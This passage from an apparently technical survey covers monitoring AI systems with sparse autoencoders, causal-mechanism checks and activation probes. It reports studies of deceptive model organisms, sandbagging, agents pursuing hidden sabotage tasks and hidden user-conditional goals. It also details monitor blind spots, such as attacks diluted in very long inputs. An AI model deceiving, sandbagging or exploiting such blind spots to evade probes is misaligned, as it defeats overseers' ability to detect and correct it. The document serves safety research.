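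Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators who looked at the top ten sentences for randomly chosen neurons found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of sets of ten random sentences. They saw patterns about as often (82%) for random directions in activation space, so a convincing pattern is weak evidence that a direction has one meaning.

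Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to BERT placing similar sentences near each other. The sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset tend to be neighbours, and therefore resemble each other. Another dataset occupies a different region, so different sentences lie furthest along the same direction.

Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets. Within a single dataset, the share was 23% to 30%. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons tied to predicting one specific token may be less prone to the illusion, especially when researchers test them on varied text, but says it could still occur.

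### What a feature dictionary learns

The usual way to build a feature dictionary is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that compresses an activation vector $h$ into a few active entries and then reconstructs it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each number in $z$ measures how active one entry is, and $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned. In a common version, training minimises

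$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda S(z),$$

where $S(z)$ is a penalty for using many entries and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

This objective is an average over the training text, so it favours common concepts. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more entry. An entry that refines a common concept might be active on one token in 100 and reduce the squared error by 0.1 each time, an average reduction of 0.001 per token. An entry for leaked passwords might be active on one token in 100,000 and reduce the error by 10 each time, an average reduction of only 0.0001 per token. Training would favour the first entry, although the second would be much more useful to an overseer. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises a similar concern. In its toy example, the autoencoder uses more and more entries to cover a single circular feature, possibly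 leaving fewer for rarer ones.

Average scores may not show that a dictionary is missing rare concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens recovers much of the behaviour of one trained on 500 million. This is encouraging for common features, but a concept that occurs once per million tokens would appear only about five times in the smaller dataset, and leaving it out of the dictionary would hardly change the average reconstruction.

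Correlations in the training data can also distort the features that a dictionary does contain. In toy models where the true features are known, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an entry for one feature absorbs part of another when the two tend to occur together, but not when they are uncorrelated. Similarly, the maze monitor could not separate the signal from the path because the two always matched.

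The data don't fully determine the dictionary either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared across dictionaries. So if a dictionary has no entry for deception, the overseer can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception internally.

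### Probes on dictionary features

A probe can use dictionary entries as its input instead of raw activations. If each entry stood for one clear concept, a probe that used only a few of them might be less likely to pick up accidental cues. But compression discards information. The dictionary in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) keeps only 64 entries per token and sets the rest to zero.

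The evidence for better transfer is mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compared dictionary features with probes on raw activations at detecting whether a question can be answered from the text provided. On familiar data, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. Results on other datasets varied widely. A few features matched the raw probe on one dataset, and both approaches did badly on another. An overseer would also have to know in advance which features would transfer.

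*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that adding dictionary probes to a set of standard methods slightly lowered performance when balanced data was plentiful. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that both raw probes and sparse autoencoders failed on new combinations of familiar concepts. A slower method that searches for the best set of active dictionary entries for each input succeeded on synthetic data.

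The clearest result in favour of dictionaries comes from image models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on dictionary features did better on unfamiliar images than classifiers built on the original representations. This result and those against dictionaries concern different kinds of model and task, so neither refutes the other. There is not yet good reason to expect a dictionary alone to close the coverage gap for language-model monitors.

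### Causal mechanisms as predictors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that internal explanations can help in unfamiliar situations. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they tried to predict whether a model's answer would be right after they changed the prompt in a way that shouldn't affect the task. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

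In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price falls within a given range. Their strongest method, *counterfactual simulation*, works roughly as follows:

1. State the mechanism. Here, the model compares the price with the lower limit and with the upper limit, and answers "yes" only if it passes both comparisons.
2. Find the part of the activations that holds the result of a comparison. If it is the right part, swapping it between two prompts changes the answer as the mechanism predicts.
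3. Given a new prompt, copy that part of its activations into the model's runs on several prompts it is known to answer correctly.
4. Check how often the answers come out as the mechanism predicts. If they often don't, the model probably didn't compute the comparison properly in the new prompt, and its answer there is suspect.

For example, suppose the item in the new prompt costs less than the upper limit. Copying that result into a run where the item is too expensive should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

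This should transfer better than an ordinary probe. A probe trained on right and wrong answers can use anything that separates them in its training data, even if the model doesn't use it, and that correlation may disappear when the prompts change. But if later layers rely on the comparison to produce the answer, that dependence is in the weights, which don't change with the prompt. Other parts of the network could still interfere in a new context, so the method tests whether the mechanism is still at work on each new prompt.

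Huang and colleagues tested five tasks, each with two kinds of change, such as typos, another language or a distracting passage. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, in one case from 98% to 71%. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 tests and improved average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods. For four of the tests, the table compares it with a probe that reads the last token of the prompt.

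| Task and change | Probe, normal → changed | Simulation, normal → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names in another language | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Instruction following, rephrased prompt | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The probe predicted better on familiar price questions, so an overseer who chose between the two methods on normal data would have picked it, even though it nearly failed when the currency changed. The last row shows that simulation can also have a substantial gap.

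Using causally important activations explains part of simulation's advantage. An ordinary probe trained on them scored 0.806 on the changed indirect-object prompts, between the other probe's 0.607 and simulation's 0.997. On the changed price prompts, it scored only 0.693. But some causally important activations in early layers predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong.

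The technique for finding the important activations is disputed. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that it can produce illusory explanations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that the critics' definition would also count sensible explanations as illusions, and that their examples result from how they trained and tested. Three researchers worked on both the reply and the 2025 paper. The predictions on changed prompts are useful evidence here because they test whether the explanation helps with something it wasn't fitted to.

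These results are compatible with the poor transfer that Rai and colleagues found, because the two studies asked different questions. Rai and colleagues asked whether a fixed circuit still reproduces the model's behaviour on a new variant. Huang and colleagues asked whether the model still uses a known mechanism, and treated its absence as a warning. An explanation that no longer describes the model can therefore still help an overseer notice that something has changed.

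Someone has to propose the mechanism before the method can be used, which is much easier for a price comparison than for an agent that edits files and sends email. On the exam questions, where the researchers knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, simulation scored 0.810 with distracting text, only slightly above the 0.770 from the model's own confidence. The experiments also tested predictions of wrong answers, not harmful actions. If an agent compared the prices correctly and then emailed them to a stranger, checking the comparison would not reveal the problem.

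## Activation monitors for language models on unfamiliar data

An activation probe needs only labelled examples, whereas counterfactual simulation, described at the end of the previous section, requires someone to first explain how the model does the task. A probe also takes very little extra compute, because the monitored model already computes the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors while using roughly a millionth of the compute. But a probe learns whatever distinguishes the labelled groups in its training examples, and those examples rarely come from the situations that worry an overseer most.

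### Fitting a linear probe

A *linear probe* turns the activations for a piece of text into one score:

$$p = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\bar a + b), \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j.$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$ in one chosen layer of the model, and $\bar a$ is the average of these vectors over $n$ tokens. The probe learns the direction $\theta$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

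Fitting one takes six steps:

1. Collect transcripts and label each one $y = 1$ if it shows the behaviour and $y = 0$ if it doesn't.
2. Run the model on each transcript and record its activations in one layer, often near the middle.
3. Average them over the relevant tokens, such as the model's reply.
4. Rescale each of the averaged numbers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the examples.
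5. Choose the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise
$$-\sum_i \big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$
The sum penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and the last term keeps the weights small.
6. Set the alarm threshold, for example at the score that only 1% of harmless transcripts exceed.

Both the last two steps can go wrong on unfamiliar data. If $\theta$ no longer separates good behaviour from bad, AUROC falls. If $\theta$ still separates them but all the scores shift up or down, AUROC stays high but the threshold is in the wrong place.

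### Stand-ins for real deception

Failures of any kind may be too rare to appear in a record of normal runs, and deception is also hard to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive. They discuss a model trained to assess loan applications, with a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to write more critical summaries of applicants from disfavoured nationalities. It may have planned to hide its reasons or just picked up a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly, and the summaries would look the same in both cases.

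In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) also note that models rarely deceive spontaneously, so developers train probes on substitutes. The easiest substitute to produce is a pair of instructions. Natarajan and colleagues describe a version in which the model receives the same factual statement as its own reply twice, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't simply rely on whether the statement turns out to be true.

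Other developers use role-play, or put the model under pressure to lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model playing a liar necessarily intends to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case a false answer may be honest. Developers can also fine-tune a model to misbehave, which produces a stand-in known as a *model organism*. But a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may only have learned an automatic response to that name.

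Transcripts can also come from a different model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) trained probes to detect *sandbagging*, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The training transcripts came from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to sandbag on maths problems, while the probes were meant for stronger models. The probes failed on one of the test models. One drawback the paper mentions is that the small model makes many mistakes even when it is trying, so its "honest" transcripts can look like underperformance too.

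### Probes trained on role-play

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured how well a probe trained on one such substitute carries over to others. They trained linear probes on role-play scenarios, using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on two datasets about a model concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging. The AUROCs were 0.706 on Insider Trading Report, 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on each of these datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 on held-out examples from the same dataset, so the coverage gaps were 0.23, 0.08 and 0.26.

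For the second group of probes, Yoo and Skapars compressed the activations to the top 100 *principal components* of the role-play data alone. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Probes trained on the other datasets did well with only these 100 components, so the information needed to tell honest from deceptive replies was available, but the role-play probe's direction didn't use it properly.

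As a simplified example, suppose the activations record whether a statement is false and whether its tone is theatrical. In the role-play data, every lie is theatrical and every honest reply is plain. Tone has a stronger effect on the activations, so the probe gives it a weight of 2 and falsehood a weight of 1. Lies score 3 and honest replies score 0, so the probe separates them perfectly. In a set of business reports, a lie in a plain tone scores 1 and an honest report in a theatrical tone scores 2, so the probe rates the honest report as more likely to be a lie. A probe that used only falsehood would separate lies from honest statements in both datasets.

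Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search to find out whether a better direction existed. Starting with no components, they trained a probe on the role-play data with each of the 100 components added in turn, and kept the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset. They repeated this until no component raised AUROC by more than 0.001. The search stopped after an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The table shows the results for the two datasets where the original probe did worst.

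| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components picked by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components picked by greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the dataset itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The greedy search nearly closes the gap, but it uses labelled examples from the new dataset. An overseer who had those examples could train a monitor on them directly. The search is useful as evidence that a transferable direction exists.

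Finding components that transfer well is harder without labels. The components with the most variance did about as well as the greedy choice on Insider Trading Confirm, but far worse on the other two datasets. The components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the original probe. Even a probe restricted to the components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the Sandbagging data did worse than chance on that data when it learned its weights from role-play.

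Yoo and Skapars therefore used a language model to assess the components. For each one, the model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring role-play examples, described how the two groups differed, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference was likely to generalise. No component was rated above 6. They kept the 19 that were rated 6 in two separate runs. This selection closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging.

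Yoo and Skapars used one small model and one training dataset, and they did not change the model's internal components to check that the descriptions of them are accurate. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset may also rely on that dataset's quirks, so part of the measured gap may reflect information about formatting or style rather than deception.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case of choosing the wrong direction. On one variant of a prompt, two probes were perfect on held-out familiar examples, but on the same new trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Someone with only the first probe might have concluded that the model had learned to hide what it knew. Reversing that probe's scores would have given an AUROC of 0.920, but an overseer needs labelled examples from the new situation to know to reverse them.

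### Different kinds of deception

A single direction may not be enough to detect deception, because a model may represent an evasive answer differently from an outright lie. Natarajan and colleagues tested this with Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. Probes trained on each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, while a probe trained with the standard pair of instructions averaged 0.689.

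They then wrote new instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and others that reworded the general request. The best single probe, chosen on a separate set of examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best deception-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. They made this choice after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what an overseer would get.

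On data generated to show one known kind of deception, the probe written for that kind beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases and was among the three best probes in 8. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but not reliably.

The largest improvement was on questions where the model's role gives it a reason to lie. The standard probe scored 0.374 on these questions, worse than chance, while a probe for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and the standard probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

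They also trained 2,000 probes to see which choices in the setup mattered. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the set of facts used as replies accounted for 2.5%. Someone who wants to widen a probe's coverage should therefore add different kinds of dishonesty before adding more facts.

How the lie came about also matters. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 model organisms, each with a hidden belief or behaviour that it denies when asked. One treats every user as female but says it doesn't know the user's gender. To check that the organisms were lying, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They refitted each detector for each organism, so no detector was used on an unfamiliar network.

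Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted → trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

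The two probes rank trained-in lies equally well, but the one trained on instruction pairs is barely better than guessing at classifying replies as honest or dishonest. This is because its threshold, set so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it, no longer falls between the honest and dishonest scores. A language model that read the tested models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to confirm that the tested models were lying.

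The way a threshold is set can also affect published results. Earlier work reported that an instruction-pair probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and the detection rate fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

### Warnings before an action

Ideally, a probe would alert an overseer before the agent acts. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports three negative results from three families of models.

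In a Qwen coding model, one direction perfectly separated the activations of a fine-tuned version from those of the original. Scores along that direction never reached the alarm threshold in the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action that someone else had begun. In a Llama model, probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (0.999), but the best probe for what the model would do next scored 0.801. Its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, training a probe in one subject area gave no benefit in another.

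The third test measured emotion-related directions in a Gemma model that had an opportunity to commit blackmail. Fomin and colleagues compared two runs that began with the same text and found that their internal states were indistinguishable until the text diverged. This is expected because activations depend only on the text so far. A probe therefore can't predict how the agent will react to an email it hasn't opened. If the model also picks its next word partly at random, a probe can only estimate how likely each reaction is.

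Other results are more encouraging. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports that linear probes predicted an agent's failures in a simulated household three steps ahead, with an AUROC of 0.989, and that the signal carried over to new types of task. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* found that a linear probe on a model's activations during reasoning predicted the safety of its final response better than people or language models that read the reasoning.

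These findings may be compatible with the negative ones. An agent that has lost track of its goal is already in a different situation three steps before it fails, and a model halfway through its reasoning has often settled on an answer. In both cases, the current situation is enough for a monitor to predict the outcome, but this is not true when a well-functioning agent is about to meet the trigger for its bad behaviour.

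### Short and long inputs

The earlier examples involved unfamiliar content, but the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* failed because of length alone. They were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google's researchers trained most of them only on short inputs, then tested them on attack requests placed before, after or within very large amounts of code. Benign test inputs built the same way averaged over 900,000 tokens.

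| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (a learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax (highest-scoring tokens) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

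The linear probe can miss a short attack in a long input because it averages scores over all the tokens. Suppose each token of a 200-token attack scores 5, each harmless token scores −1, and the alarm goes off when the average is above 0. If the attack comes with 200 harmless tokens, the average is 2 and the probe catches it. If the same attack is in an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9987 and the probe misses it, even though the attack's tokens still score 5 each.

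Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this, because the maximum is 5 in both inputs. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one in 100,000 harmless tokens scores above the threshold, an input of 1,000 harmless tokens has about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and an input of 900,000 is almost certain to cause one. Averaging within short windows is a compromise that keeps a single stray token from triggering the alarm and keeps the rest of the input from diluting a real attack's score.

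The figures for linear probes probably overstate their weakness. The researchers tuned their training setup for larger probes, and on public datasets their linear probe did much worse than ordinary logistic regression (median AUROC of 0.81 against about 0.95). The attention probe, however, did well on those datasets and still missed most of the long attacks.

Training on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much. A new design was enough to handle long inputs, but good results across all the test conditions also required varied training data. The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, and only 41 of its 3,175 training examples were of that kind. The new designs also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

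### Probes that carried over well

McKenzie and colleagues report one of the best results for probes trained on synthetic data. They used examples written by GPT-4o to train probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. On six other datasets, five of them real text such as medical notes, the probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91.

This may be an easier problem than deception. The text usually makes clear whether a conversation is high-stakes, and examples are plentiful. GPT-4o also labelled the training and test data, and the researchers discarded cases it rated as ambiguous. Even so, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Individual words could mislead the probe. It flagged a conversation about someone collecting a food delivery through an emergency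 exit, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

Adding 32 real labelled examples from the new datasets improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best language-model monitor. The synthetic examples remained useful even when 256 real ones were available.

The strongest evidence on sabotage by agents comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to know is false. In most transcripts, the model answers a question and then a follow-up, such as whether its answer was accurate, and either reply can be a lie. Other models or scripts wrote nearly all of the text. The researchers then tested the probes on agents carrying out computer tasks, some of which also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task.

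One monitoring method adds a question after each of the agent's actions, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for. It records the probe's score with the answer "No" filled in, then with "Yes", and subtracts one score from the other. If an unfamiliar codebase raises both scores by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the increase, but unfamiliar data can also shift the scores in other ways.

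With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false alarm rate, where one probe design's detection rate on steps after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of the language model Kimi K3. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the full training set size of about 153,000 examples.

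This is good evidence that a probe trained on a large and varied collection of artificial lies can also work on an agent's actions, which look quite different. It is weaker evidence about spontaneous sabotage, because the agents were following instructions. The researchers also used the test data to set the thresholds for the 1% comparison. On BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long runs. An overseer who doesn't know what form the sabotage will take can't ask such a specific question.

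*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs at a low false alarm rate. A linear probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on recorded runs of a Gemini agent, which were replayed through a smaller model to obtain activations. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

### Hidden goals that appear only for some users

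Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on eight models fine-tuned to lie, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that hides deliberate underperformance in maths.

Better training data may not be the only reason the probes did well. A much simpler method asks the model whether it lied and compares its probabilities of admitting and denying it. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the most elaborate probe.

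The eighth organism recommends a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions say that the user is an enterprise customer. It denies to everyone that it has this goal. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false alarm rate, but only 2% of those to free-tier users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may in some sense not believe it has the goal when talking to a free user. An auditor who questioned it through a free account would get a reassuring probe score, even though the goal was in the weights.

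### Replaying a transcript

Some of these tests replayed transcripts through a model that hadn't written them, so the monitors didn't have the original computation. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) studied in four models how much a monitor loses without it. In the main task, a model judges whether someone in an anecdote was in the wrong, and the user hints at the answer they want. The monitor has to detect whether the hint changed the model's answer.

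For each of four models, one monitor was trained on the original run and others on altered versions of it. One version paraphrased the user's message, another put the whole conversation into a single message as quoted text, and a third added an instruction explaining that the conversation was a replay. Every monitor was tested on predicting what happened in the original run. The monitor trained on the original run did best in all four models, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but it beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014.

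The benefit was often larger for anecdotes where paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without the hint, so the original activations seem to matter most where behaviour depends on exact wording. Every method did worse on these anecdotes. A simple measure of the model's confidence in its answer, which had done well overall, lost up to 0.275 in AUROC.

Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested each monitor on the same version of the transcripts, so the figure of 0.014 doesn't measure the size of a coverage gap. Their experiment shows that the altered activations still contain most of the relevant information, but not whether a monitor trained on one version would work on another. When Yoo and Skapars trained probes on the new datasets, they similarly found that the top 100 components contained enough information.

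Monitors trained separately on a model's own text and on other text could do equally well, while a monitor trained on one kind might fail on the other without retraining. This could happen if the relevant patterns lie in different directions for the two kinds of text, as Asvin G. and Lindsey found for uncertainty. To measure any drop in performance, researchers would have to train a monitor on the paraphrased transcripts and run it unchanged on the originals.

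### Deferring uncertain cases

If an overseer can't train a probe for every situation, it could at least use another model when the probe is unsure. The Gemini researchers use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The system passes inputs that score at or below $\tau_1$, flags those that score at or above $\tau_2$, and sends the rest to a larger language model, which decides. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

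McKenzie and colleagues tried a similar scheme. They sent the inputs with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two models' scores. The combination often did better than either model alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

But a score near the threshold indicates ambiguity, not unfamiliarity. In the 900,000-token example, the attack scores −0.9987 and an entirely harmless input scores −1. Both are far from the threshold of 0, so the linear probe would confidently pass the attack without sending it to the larger model. Similarly, the probe that scored 0.080 in *The Truth Was Never Gone* had almost perfectly reversed rankings, and reversal doesn't make a score look uncertain.

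### Detecting unusual activations

A detector of unusual activations ignores the probe's score and asks whether the activations resemble those of normal transcripts. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(\bar a)^2 = (\bar a - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\bar a - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the normal activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how they vary together. The distance is large when the activations are far from the average in a direction where they normally vary little. An overseer can fit this detector without any examples of failure, and it can catch inputs that the probe gets confidently wrong.

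However, unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. A new language or programming framework could also produce unusual activations, so an alarm means only that the probe's accuracy on that input is unknown.

The detector can also miss a change that matters. Suppose activations have 100 independent components, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For normal transcripts, $D^2$ averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. If a failure shifts one component by 5 standard deviations, a probe along that component would detect it easily. But the shift raises $D^2$ by only 25 on average, less than two standard deviations, so the detector would miss many of these failures.

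If a new state produces the same averaged activations as a familiar one, neither deferral nor the detector can help, because both are calculated from $\bar a$. Averaging can cause this, as when a short attack appears in a very long input. It can also happen because the model doesn't represent what is different about the situation. Suppose an agent misidentifies a folder as temporary files and deletes it, but the folder holds the only copy of a customer's records. The agent's activations may be the same as on the hundreds of occasions when it really was deleting temporary files. If so, the probe gives a confident low score, and the distance from normal is small.

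An overseer could also send the larger model a random sample of the confident cases. The sample doesn't depend on the activations, so it can include states like this one, and the larger model might check whether a backup exists. But a 1% sample would miss about 99% of these states.

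## Searching for failure states with an adversary

In random testing, nearly all runs cover situations the agent handles well. An *adversary* is a program that chooses situations to make the agent fail. Some adversaries choose only among situations the agent would meet anyway, which helps find rare failures. Others change part of the environment, such as the opponent in a game or the user in a conversation, and can lead the agent into states that never appear in its normal traces.

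### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, built an adversary that stays within the normal distribution. They tested it on two kinds of simulated agent. One drives a car around randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body and fails if the body falls over. Each run has a starting condition $x$ (the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose), drawn from a fixed distribution with density $p(x)$. Chance also affects the rest of the run, so let $f_*(x)$ be the probability that a run from $x$ ends in failure.

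If $f_*$ were known, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the condition where $f_*$ is highest. But a typical humanoid agent failed only once in 110,000 runs. Testing it for about 300,000 runs, as many as its whole training took, would produce only two or three failures, far too few to train a predictor.

Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. Their method has five steps:

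1. During training, save each run's starting condition and outcome, along with how far training had progressed and how much random noise was in the agent's actions.
2. Discard the earliest runs, when the agent failed very often.
3. Train a small network $f$ to predict failure from the saved information.
4. Draw a large batch of starting conditions from the normal distribution (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid) and compute $f$ for each one. This is cheap because it doesn't require running the agent.
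5. Run the finished agent from the condition with the highest predicted risk. If it doesn't fail, draw a new batch and try again.

The search uses only the ranking of the conditions, so it can work even when the predicted failure probabilities are far too high. A weak agent might fall from an awkward pose half the time, and the finished agent only once in a thousand runs. If awkward poses are the riskiest for both, the search will still pick them.

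The table shows how many runs each method needed on average to find one failure. Each figure is the median over five agents.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Search with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The savings in time were smaller because training the predictor also takes time. Including that training, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, where random testing took 77 hours per failure. Larger batches reduced the median number of runs the humanoid search needed, from 173 with 1,000 poses per batch to 11 with 100,000. But they also concentrate the search on whatever the predictor rates worst, so an overseer who wants varied failures may prefer smaller batches.

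Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler adversary that replays the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, it needed a median of about 10,000 runs to find a failure. It found no failures in one agent, which had learned to handle every replayed condition but still fell when started from others.

### Estimating the failure rate from risky starts

A search that goes straight to the riskiest conditions doesn't show how often the agent fails in ordinary use. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues apply importance sampling to the starting conditions. They draw them with density

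$$q(x) = \frac{\sqrt{f(x)}\,p(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \sqrt{f(x)}\,p(x).$$

In practice, they draw a condition from the normal distribution, keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draw again. After $n$ runs, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t = \frac{Z}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{c_t}{\sqrt{f(x_t)}},$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if run $t$ failed and 0 if it didn't.

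Suppose a humanoid starts from only two kinds of pose, and the predictor is exactly right about both.

| | Ordinary poses | Awkward poses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal starts | 99% | 1% |
| Failure probability | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Square root of that probability | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Share × square root | 0.00099 | 0.001 |
| Share of test runs | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| What each failure counts as | 1.99 | 0.0199 |

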